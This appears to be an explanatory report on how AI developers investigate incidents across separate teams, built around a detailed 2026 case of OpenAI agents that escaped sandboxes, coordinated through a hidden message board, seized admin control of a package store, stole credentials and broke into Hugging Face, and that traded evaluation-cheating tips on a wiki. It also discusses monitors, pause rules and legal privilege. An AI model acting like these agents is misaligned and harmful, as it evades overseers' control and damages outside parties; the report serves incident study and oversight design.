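# How AI developers investigate model and tooling incidents across separate teams, with and without independent technical review

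## What an AI incident is and who investigates it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI model, or a tool or system around it, did something harmful or outside what its developer intended, or came close to doing so. The best-known developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train large general-purpose models. Each company's own staff usually investigate its incidents by reconstructing what happened, looking for the causes and deciding what to change. Engineers in aviation and online services have done this kind of work for decades, but AI developers face two added difficulties. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line, so it can surprise the people who trained it. The evidence is also spread across several teams, some of which the company has deliberately walled off from the others.

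A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses count as incidents, and investigators value them because they expose a fault before anyone has paid for it. In May 2026, for instance, an agent in a training run at OpenAI tried to get around a block on internet access and failed, as OpenAI recounted that August in a technical report on a more serious event. (An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act and not only answer.)

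A contributing cause is any condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less harmful. Most incidents have several. The root cause is the one that an investigation names as most basic, but people dispute the idea because investigators have to choose where to stop asking why. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its seven astronauts in 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. The presidential commission traced the accident past the seal to managers who had overridden engineers' objections to launching in the cold. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, traced it further back, to how NASA had won the shuttle's funding. NASA had told Congress that the programme would largely pay for itself, and from then on the money depended on the launch schedule.

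How far an investigation traces the causes of an incident determines what the organisation repairs. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), warned that an explanation which ends with individuals leads to remedies aimed at individuals, such as ethics training or forced resignations, and leaves the conditions around them in place. Stopping early has some merit, though, because engineers can fix a technical cause, for example by replacing a seal, but cannot renegotiate a federal budget.

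A postmortem is a written review of an incident that covers its timeline, causes and repairs. Many software firms write blameless postmortems, in which reviewers ask why an action seemed sensible at the time instead of whom to punish.

### Four kinds of incident

- Faults in serving a model, that is, in the machinery that runs a finished model for its users. In August and early September 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure lowered the quality of some answers from its model Claude.
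- Faults in training tools. The agent of May 2026 was trying to reach the internet because OpenAI had, without meaning to, set it a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open.
- Unwanted behaviour in a released model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.
- Agents acting outside their assigned scope. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation (a test of what a model can do or tends to do) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

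Agents drew most of the attention in 2026. In the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) counted a dozen or so cases at OpenAI alone and noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed models that got out of their test environments.

These kinds of incident overlap. The spreadsheet task began as a defect in a training tool and, within the same run, became an agent's attempt to break through a network control. Filing such an event under one category sends it to only one team. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories, and that recognising behaviour that doesn't fit can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes much of a model's behaviour).

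### Who sees what

The division of labour varies between companies and changes often. The table lists the groups that most large developers have in some form and the evidence each group sees in its ordinary work.

| Group | What it can see | What usually lies outside its view |
|---|---|---|
| Training research | Training tasks, scoring rules, changes in behaviour over a run | What the model's actions did to shared systems |
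| Evaluation | Test set-ups, scores, transcripts (records of single agent runs) | Whether the same oddity turned up earlier in training |
| Infrastructure | Servers, shared credentials, outages | Why a model produced the load |
| On-call security | Alerts, network traffic, logins | The model's reasoning, and what the test permitted |
| Alignment | Signs of cheating or deception in a model's reasoning text, across many runs | Network logs and the state of the servers |
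| Legal | Contracts, duties to notify, outsiders' demands | The technical meaning of the evidence |
| Board's safety committee | Summaries and recommendations from management | Raw evidence of any kind |

A group may also have a good monitoring tool but use it mainly somewhere other than where a problem occurs. OpenAI had long monitored its models' chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Before the summer of 2026, it focused that monitoring on employees' use of coding agents and did less of it on research workloads, where the trouble arose.

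OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group that sits between its specialists and its board. The group, made up of safety leaders from different functions, assesses what new models can do and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then advises the company's leadership. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees all of this work. Outside lawyers also took part in the response to the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI retained experts to assist them, including the security firm CrowdStrike, who did some of the work. This arrangement can place findings under legal privilege, which lets a company withhold communications with its lawyers, and some work done for them, from courts and opposing parties.

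Reorganisations change which teams are responsible for what. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relied on a Financial Times report, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and spread the work across other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. If the Financial Times was right, anyone who needed the team's earlier assessments in August first had to find out who now kept them.

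### Why developers divide information

Some barriers between teams are deliberate. In 2025 OpenAI created more compartments, which are groups whose information is closed to colleagues without a stated need to know it. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* described "information tenting", under which only people whom the company had formally "read in" to a project could see or discuss its material, regardless of seniority. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) traced the news to a Financial Times story, whose unnamed sources close to OpenAI said the company moved faster after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training that model on the output of OpenAI's models. Tenting would not prevent such training, since a rival needs only the answers that a public model gives.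 A spokesperson denied that the measures were a response to any particular breach.

A Reuters investigation in late 2026 described looser access controls. In NDTV's syndicated version, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository, where anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared one does not contain model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI could restrict access to a few projects while sharing most of its other code widely.

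Developers have good reasons to limit what each team can see. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Trade secrets are easier to steal. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details of its GPT-4 model. OpenAI replied that the hacker had reached only the Slack channels open to the whole company, which is close to an argument for limiting what every employee can read. According to NDTV, the shared repository was so dense that it may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now sift through that much material.

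Organisation scholars treat such secrecy as normal. Costas and Grey argue in *Secrecy at Work* that secrecy exists in all organisations and clearly serves to protect knowledge from competitors. Borpujari (2021), who studied the Manhattan Project, describes a trade-off for innovators between including people to gain ideas and excluding them for security. City AM reported that the tents at OpenAI frustrated some teams and slowed their work together.

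Need-to-know rules are a problem for investigators because they require people to justify access before they get it, and at the start of a case nobody knows which project the cause is in.

Rules against leaks can also make people reluctant to talk. OpenAI and Anthropic both closely guard their model architecture, the internal design of their models. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* recounts how OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 after a leak inquiry on that subject. The company said that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns; the three dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or speak with third parties. Korbak has a stake in the dispute, but if he is even partly right, any inquiry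 that depends on interviews would suffer.

### Structural secrecy

An organisation's ordinary divisions also keep knowledge from the people who need it, even when nobody has deliberately restricted it. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy and lists its mechanisms: people in one part of a large organisation cannot observe what people in another part do, specialists use language that outsiders cannot follow, summaries for executives leave things out, and rules that send every document to everyone produce piles that nobody reads.

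NASA had tried to guard against this with an adversarial review before each launch and with safety panels inside and outside the agency. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and reviewers could not master the evidence on each. They relied on briefings from the engineers responsible and could challenge only what those engineers presented. Vaughan also found, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that a tendency toward secrecy within the silos scattered knowledge further. Deliberate compartments and structural secrecy can therefore reinforce each other.

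An incident can occur without concealment. Vaughan examined archived documents on the Challenger disaster and found that managers had followed the rules, although many people believed they had broken them to hide the booster problem from their superiors. She called the disaster a mistake rather than misconduct, contrary to the public reading of the commission's report.

In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the significance of such messages. This was structural secrecy, which OpenAI's open floor did not prevent. OpenAI responded with structural changes, centralising its incident response and naming who owns which decision.

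Executives can also receive a warning and not act on it. According to Frenkel and colleagues, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the release on time. The reporters saw messages and spoke with workers whom they did not name. If their account is accurate, the executives knew of the concern and chose to proceed, so neither structural secrecy nor concealment explains their decision, and a new reporting channel would not have changed it.

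### Three degrees of independence

In an independent technical review, the people who examine the evidence have the skill to judge it and do not answer to those responsible for the failed system. Few reviewers fully meet both conditions.

Another team in the same company has the closest access to the evidence. Its members know the systems, can start the same day, and need only an executive's approval to see compartmented work, but they also work for that executive. A board committee is more independent of management but sees mostly what management brings to it.

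An outside investigator whom the company invites or hires has a separate reputation and employer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident with help from a Redwood Research researcher; three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic went further in October 2026 and gave six METR staff access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports this step alongside a concern among researchers that developers can sway outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the four conditions Anthropic set for such evaluators: expertise, financial and operational independence,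 sufficient access, and freedom to publish.

Anthropic likened the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. METR's access is similar, but it lacks an examiner's authority, because regulators can send examiners without the bank's consent, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

A body with its own legal powers can investigate without being invited. The usual model is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air crashes and can subpoena records and witnesses. A commenter on the forum posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms for the review and asked for "NTSB-level access" and editorial independence. Failing that, the commenter wanted a law compelling companies to submit to investigation once an incident passed a set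 severity.

Legal powers would settle who may investigate, but they would not by themselves end the kind of dependence that Vaughan found at NASA. Outside panels there had formal oversight of every aspect of the technical work, yet they still relied on the booster engineers for their understanding of the boosters. The House committee that investigated the Challenger accident after the presidential commission also concluded that administrators and regulators had known only what the work groups told them.

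## Recognising that separate warnings belong to one incident

The early signs of an incident at an AI developer can reach different people, each of whom may find a harmless explanation for the one they see. The Hugging Face incident is an unusually detailed example. Three times between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI staff saw agents getting past controls meant to contain them. Each time, the work continued or resumed within days, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until July 20.

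Public information about the May and June events comes only from OpenAI. METR (2026) looked mostly at July 7 to 13 and did not cover the earlier events or OpenAI's own investigation. US House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui also questioned the company. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), OpenAI replied without handing over its logs. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient.

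### From late May to July 21

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers. Most of the agents should not be able to reach one another, and many should not be able to reach the internet. Because they sometimes need to install software, they shared an internal package store, a copy of a commercial product called Artifactory. On May 12 an agent in a training run lacked a file and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI later searched its records and found that an agent had written a stray file there as early as April 20, five weeks before the first sighting by staff that it describes.

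The table starts with that sighting. Its last column is partly inference, because OpenAI has not published who told whom and has named only the leaders responsible for incident detection and response as unaware of the message board.

| Date (2026) | Who saw what | What they decided | Who had not been told |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of internet access that the rules did not allow | OpenAI describes no decision; evaluations continued | The incident-response leaders, who still did not know in early July |
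| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board and as a way across the network | The evaluation could run on | Apparently the same leaders |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic brought the store down late on July 4. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Take the store offline, keep its data, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild | The leaders, about the message board and what it meant |
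| July 7 | Staff had the rebuilt store and its new restrictions in place | Resume cyber evaluations | Apparently the same leaders |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI noticed agents breaking into Hugging Face | None | Hugging Face |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin, and OpenAI learned of it | Ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face, about an involvement that OpenAI did not yet suspect |
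| July 19 | Security staff received an alert about unusual use of credentials tied to the store | Stop the running evaluations, five and a half hours later | Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service | Contact Hugging Face and compare evidence | The public, until July 21 |

When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence on July 20, they quickly established that their warnings belonged to one incident. Hugging Face's staff had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's responders had found, and Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. By then, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported METR's finding that about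 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board had joined in.

Each company had seen only part of the event. Hugging Face had reported an intruder to law enforcement but had been unable to say who it was. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's security team worked through more than 17,000 recorded events with a model run on its own machines, because the safety filters on leading commercial models blocked the analysis. Even on July 21 the two companies gave materially different accounts of how the agents had got in. Because the companies' views of the event differed so much, a shared server name and a pair of matching credentials did more to connect them than any description of the attack could have.

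### How long the warnings waited

The alert that finally set off a company-wide response came on July 19, 54 days after the internal team's sighting and 22 days after the June 27 alert. The break-in had begun on July 11, 46 days after the sighting and two weeks after the June alert, so even a slow response to either might have been in time.

The repair in early July held for much less time. The rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6, and agents reached an outside website again at 00:06 on July 8, about 47 hours later. Even that figure overstates how well the repair held, because cyber evaluations resumed only on July 7 and the agents doing them needed at most about a day. Three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store, around midday on July 6, may have been a warning. OpenAI has not said who made them. If agents did, then the new restrictions were working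 but the agents were still looking for a way out, and whoever approved the restart would have wanted to know both.

On July 19, responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on a weekend, and July 4 was a national holiday. OpenAI does not mention staffing as a factor, and WIRED noted that the company had not explained why the alert about the July 4 outage came only the next day. Still, an on-call responder probably has fewer specialists available on a weekend, which is a good reason to decide in advance whom to call and what to do if nobody answers.

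### What each group could have concluded

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, uses "should have" instead and lists weaknesses in the company's escalation of early warnings as one of the causes. Axios reported more bluntly, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

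The hindsight argument is worth considering, because people who know how an incident ended find the early signs clearer than they looked at the time, and pick them out from many others that led nowhere. OpenAI's later review covered millions of agent runs, but the company has not published how many oddities its teams came across in May and June, so outsiders cannot tell how much these three stood out. They can still set the outcome aside and ask what each group could have concluded from the facts it had.

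In late May, the internal team knew that an agent was exchanging messages through the store and that agents had got onto the internet when they should not have. Both broke limits that OpenAI had already set. Even without foreseeing an attack on another company, the team could have concluded that the sandbox was leaking and that other runs using the same store probably had the same leak, but not much more. OpenAI wrote only that a team had observed instances of disallowed access, and the team may have known nothing about the flaw behind them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) went further, claiming that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were exploiting a flaw to reach the open internet. On the same day in late May, agents in an unrelated workload wrote files to other people's Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI found no evidence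 connecting this with the July break-in, and it has not said whether the team saw those writes.

The on-call staff of June 27 had more evidence. They had worked out that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a way across the network. They also had an explanation for the activity. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, so its agents are supposed to probe things. Responders can easily stop worrying about an alarm once they know its source. But the agents' task was to break into the targets set by the evaluation, and the shared store was not one of them. Checking the store's user list would probably have changed the decision, because agents had created two administrator accounts for themselves the evening before the alert.

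On July 5 the responders recognised a compromised server and dealt with that competently. They removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the store's maker. OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders" of incident detection and response at that point. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a post quoted by WIRED that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". He added that the working theory that day had been wildly different from what the company later learned.

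Yet on-call staff had traced an alert to an improvised message board on June 27. If their leaders had not heard of it by July 5, the information was lost within incident response, in addition to any gap between research and security. Structural secrecy between departments would explain why the May sighting was not passed on, but it explains the June 27 case less well, because the people who knew were the ones responding to alerts.

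Responders could also have read the agents' messages, which were in the data they preserved when they took the store offline. The messages showed agents sharing commands and credentials. An alignment specialist who read them might have asked whether models that had used a message board in training would build another one on the rebuilt server. On July 8, agents from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed built one there.

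On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer might, whether the attack had touched its data. It also had some reason to ask whether Hugging Face's evidence contained anything of OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had blamed an autonomous AI agent running on an unknown model, and OpenAI had spent July 5 and 6 cleaning up after agents that had taken over a server. If Hugging Face had already found the OpenAI server's name by then, that question might have revealed the link up to three days earlier. This would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but agents were still active inside OpenAI's own network until July 19.

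A German programming wiki may have provided a further warning outside the company. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents spent about two months using the largely dormant wiki as a message board to trade tips on cheating in evaluations. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the incident but did not say when it learned of it. The wiki's moderators were already deleting pages in June. If OpenAI's staff also knew before July 11, one more group had seen agents coordinating through a public or shared system, and it is harder to believe that nobody could have understood what this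 meant. If they found out later, the wiki has no bearing on what they should have noticed.

On balance, the argument that the warnings were clear only in hindsight excuses the failure to predict the Hugging Face break-in, but little else. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Staff saw agents breaking both limits, but the people who ran incident response did not find out.

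### Joining the warnings

Every internal warning in the table concerned the same package store, and the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all led back to the same evaluation. If a log had filed each anomaly under the affected system, whichever team reported it, the responder who looked up the store on June 27 would have seen the May observation. Filing by type of anomaly would have sent the two warnings to different teams. Filing by system also requires little disclosure between compartmented projects, because a team can record that an agent misused a shared server without revealing which model the team was training or why.

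As its own remedy, OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) to its existing incident response plan. The main elements are triggers that define which observations people must pass on, clearer ownership of the response, and clearer authority to make decisions.

OpenAI's draft list of severity triggers includes attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and getting past another company's security controls. Each trigger will carry a severity level with a set response. With a written list, the person who sees something odd does not have to judge how important it is, which is the step where the May and June warnings seem to have stalled. The late May sighting would have met two of the triggers.

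The list seems tailored to the last incident, and OpenAI warns that future ones may look different. Adding a trigger for any breach of a limit set for a run, harmful or not, would catch behaviour that nobody had thought to list, but it would also produce more reports to read.

OpenAI promises to specify which teams must join the response to a misalignment incident. That is an improvement, but each team on the list may wait for the others to act. The incident also needs a named owner from the first report until the decision to close it, with an explicit handover at the end of each shift.

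On June 27 the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI's account does not make clear who would have had the final say if they had advised stopping it. The new protocol is supposed to establish who decides on pausing or ending work, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart. A responder who must first ask the owner of the schedule has little real authority when managers are pressing to keep a release on time, as Frenkel and colleagues reported they were at OpenAI.

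OpenAI could stop a model when it chose to. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI described a separate case on July 20 in which it had paused a pre-release model that left its sandbox and posted to the code-hosting site GitHub.

Restarting deserves at least as much care. By July 7 OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and that seems to have been enough for it to resume. Whoever approves a restart should also ask a specialist in model behaviour why the agents went looking for a route. If nobody can answer yet, restarting on a small scale under close watch would at least limit the damage from a wrong guess.

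People with the authority to stop work also need the technical means to do it. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on the evening of July 19 but did not fully block new launches until July 20. OpenAI is now building tools to halt work across the company by type of workload, agent or evaluation.

### The 30-minute rule

The most concrete change concerns automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and its actions. When a monitor flags something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff may end the run. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

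A run now continues after an alarm only if somebody can show that the alarm was false, whereas on June 27 the evaluation continued because nobody had shown a need to stop it.

If the rule had covered the security tool that raised the alert on July 19, responders would have paused the runs by 13:03 UTC, even with the full 30 minutes for notice and another 30 for checking. That would have been an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the stored secrets.

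Whether the rule would have changed what happened on June 27 depends on what counts as a false alarm. The alert that day was accurate, but staff traced it to an authorised test, and a responder in a hurry could record that as a false positive. The rule therefore needs to count an alert as false only if the activity did not happen or someone had permitted that specific activity. Tracing the alert to an evaluation should not be enough.

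The price of the rule is needless pauses, and their number depends on three things:

needless pauses = number of runs × false alarms per run × share of false alarms that staff cannot clear in time

Take an invented developer with 10,000 agent runs a day, or 300,000 in a 30-day month. All the figures are made up for illustration.

| False alarms per run | False alarms a month | Needless pauses if staff clear 80% in time | Needless pauses if staff clear 50% in time | Needless pauses if the system stops runs without waiting for staff |
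|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 150 | 300 |

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs a day and catches the two dangerous runs that occur each month. If it raises a false alarm on one run in 10,000, and staff clear 80% of false alarms in time to prevent a pause, six of the month's eight pauses are needless. If it raises a false alarm on one run in 1,000, it produces ten a day and 60 of the month's 62 pauses are needless, even though it is right about 99.9% of harmless runs.

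Whether that is too many depends on how much disruption each pause causes. If each pause holds up one run for four hours, 60 pauses cause 240 hours of delay, spread over many runs. After the break-in, OpenAI withdrew ExploitGym and shut down the family of research models involved, and on August 26 its largest planned training run was still on hold. A developer could accept many four-hour pauses to avoid losses like those. The effect on staff may be more worrying. People who clear ten false alarms a day get used to finding harmless explanations, and the on-call responders on June 27 reached a harmless explanation even without that practice.

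The last column matters because OpenAI wants to handle severe cases without human involvement. It is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff do not respond, and its stated end goal is fully autonomous shutdown. That would save the half hour of checking, during which an agent can do a great deal. But every false alarm would also cause a pause, so the monitor would have to be far more accurate before people would accept it.

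All of this assumes that the monitor raises an alarm. OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the evaluations in the Hugging Face incident, but it estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. It now requires such monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, undergo training or evaluations that involve tools.

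The method may also be becoming less effective. According to Nolan, OpenAI found that the chain of thought of Astra, its next major model, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's. If so, warnings from staff who happen to notice something will matter more. OpenAI has promised to sort and escalate those too, but the 30-minute limits apply to its monitors' alerts, and it has published no deadline for staff reports such as the one its internal team could have made in late May.

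## Choosing the investigators and giving them the records

When an AI developer has no rule for choosing who leads an incident inquiry, the job tends to fall to whoever answered the first alert. For example, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of June 27, they in effect began and ended the inquiry themselves.

### Four possible leaders

The table gives typical strengths and weaknesses, since companies divide the work differently.

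| Leader | Knowledge | Speed | Access | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that owns the failed system | Deep on that system, thin on everything around it | Can start at once | Its own records | High: it judges its own design and bears the cost of a pause |
| Central incident team | General; has to learn each system | Fast if someone is always on call | Wide, if executives grant it in advance | Low, unless its own response was part of the problem |
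| Security | Strong on break-ins, weaker on why a model acted as it did | Fast | Network and login records, seldom training records | Moderate: its own controls may have failed |
| Outside counsel | Law; relies on hired experts for the rest | Slower, since experts need contracts and briefing | Wide, if executives insist | High: its job is to protect the company in court |

The owning team's knowledge is hard to replace. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed people who investigate computer break-ins. Several said that a newly hired firm works less efficiently because it has to learn the company's systems while working out how far the damage extends. One lawyer, however, said that asking a firm to investigate the failure of its own security work is "almost like an inherent conflict of interest". Both views concerned outside contractors, but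 they apply just as well to internal teams.

It can also be unclear which team at an AI developer owns the failed system. The Hugging Face incident involved a shared package store with a security flaw, an evaluation that included tasks no model had ever solved, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The people responsible for any one of the three could have found a real contributing cause in their own area and stopped investigating.

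Security staff have the logs and are used to preserving evidence. Their methods linked OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face within about a day of the July 19 alert. These methods could show which machines the agents had reached, but not why agents with separate tasks had cooperated. To explain the cooperation, OpenAI's researchers reviewed the models' reasoning text from earlier training runs.

A central incident team knows less about each system than the team responsible for it, but it has no system of its own to defend. Its members need clearance for every compartment before an incident occurs, because need-to-know rules would otherwise delay the start of an investigation.

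A central team's weakness is that its own decisions may be part of the incident. In OpenAI's case, an inquiry would have to examine the advice given on June 27 and the decision to resume evaluations on July 7. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, separately from its technical report, but did not say who was conducting that review. The reviewer should come from outside the incident team and preferably be chosen by the board's safety committee, because the executives who oversee the team also have a stake in the findings.

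The central team is probably the best choice to lead the investigation of a serious incident, with an engineer from each owning team assigned to guide it. The owning team can handle a small fault that stays inside its own system, and security can lead when an outsider breaks in. Companies tend to turn to outside counsel when they expect lawsuits.

### When lawyers lead

Outside lawyers direct many investigations of computer break-ins. CrowdStrike, the security firm that later worked on the Hugging Face incident, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020, according to Schwarcz and colleagues.

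Companies involve lawyers early partly to gain legal privilege. In the US, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to give or obtain legal advice, including communications with experts whom the lawyer needs in order to advise. Work-product protection covers documents that lawyers and their experts prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Neither protection makes the facts secret. Opponents in court can usually get the server logs, but they may not get the expert's explanation of them.

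Investigating a break-in serves both legal and business purposes, so courts have to decide which was the main reason for the work. They look at who hired, supervised and paid the experts, what the experts wrote, and who received it.

In 2019, an intruder stole personal data on about 100 million customers of the American bank Capital One. The day after discovering the breach, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and together they engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate at the lawyers' direction. Mandiant's report set out a timeline, the controls that had failed and the repairs the bank should make. Customers sued and asked for the report. The bank refused to hand it over, but lost that dispute in 2020.

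On May 26, 2020, a magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to produce Mandiant's forensic report on its data breach. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Capital One Ordered to Produce Forensic Report in Data Breach Class Action*, the judge accepted that a lawsuit had been likely when Mandiant did its work, but concluded that Mandiant would have prepared the report in the same form anyway. The district court upheld the order on June 25. It considered only work-product protection, according to National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* (2020), so the ruling does not settle the scope of attorney-client privilege.

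Several details had weakened the bank's claim of privilege. Capital One had signed an ordinary, unprivileged contract with Mandiant in January 2019, before the breach, according to Hunton's *Forensic Report Deemed Not Privileged Capital One Ordered to Release Report*. The law firm Willkie (2020) adds that the bank relabelled Mandiant's fees as legal expenses only in December 2019, and that the report went to about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm.

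Sharing the report creates a problem for investigators. A report can prevent the next incident only if the people who run the systems read it, but the court treated the bank's sharing of its report with technical and management staff as a sign that the report served business purposes.

Schwarcz and colleagues examined how such rulings affect investigations. From 2020 to 2022 they held 69 interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, with lawyers, forensic investigators (specialists who reconstruct break-ins from the traces left on computers), insurers and others. They asked a common set of questions and followed up on the answers. At least two of the three researchers attended each interview. They took notes because recording would have put participants off, and later sent each participant a summary to correct. Interviews like these can show how people work and how they explain it but, as the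 researchers acknowledge, cannot establish how common a practice is or what caused it.

In one interview study of security incidents, none of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half told them, as standard practice, not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. When lawyers allowed a report, they usually shaped its wording. A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days over whether he could write that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers said they were less likely to want a report if the company's security had been very poor, so the incidents people could learn the most from may be the least documented.

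Lawyers also controlled who could talk to whom. The strictest wanted to be included in every email and call. Most limited strategic discussions to a small group of decision makers, so the employees who knew the systems best might supply one fact and then have to leave the call. Investigators complained that sending requests through lawyers caused delays, and one warned that short-lived evidence could disappear in the meantime. They also said that lawyers who relayed security recommendations often got them wrong or left parts out.

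*Lessons Lost*, by Woods and colleagues, also reports 69 expert interviews, along with data on commercial relationships and a workshop to check the results. The same three researchers wrote it with Rainer Böhme, and the interviews are presumably the same ones, so the paper offers little independent confirmation.

The lawyers did this partly because early theories are often wrong, and a mistaken email can resurface in court years later. One described a chief executive who immediately blamed the intrusion on a compromise of the IT director's computer, although timestamps later showed that the intrusion had begun earlier. If an expert recommends nine repairs in writing and the company makes three, an opponent can blame the next incident on the other six. Some lawyers also thought that security firms padded their recommendations with stock advice to sell more services. Many believed that the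 courts had decided the Capital One case wrongly and had left them unable to predict which reports would stay confidential.

Not all lawyers agreed, and one said that a judge would see a missing report as an obvious attempt to hide information. Schwarcz and colleagues also raise the more cynical possibility that stressing confidentiality helps lawyers keep their central role in this work.

The risks the lawyers describe justify having a lawyer read a report before it circulates. They are a weaker reason not to write one, particularly at an AI developer, where the people who must change a model's training may never have spoken to the people who investigated its behaviour.

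After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. Lawyers in the study used similar arrangements to support claims of privilege. But OpenAI also asked CrowdStrike and its other advisers to check key findings and help identify changes to technology, policies and procedures, which is an ordinary business purpose. If someone sought CrowdStrike's work in a lawsuit, a court following the Capital One reasoning would have to ask which purpose had driven the work.

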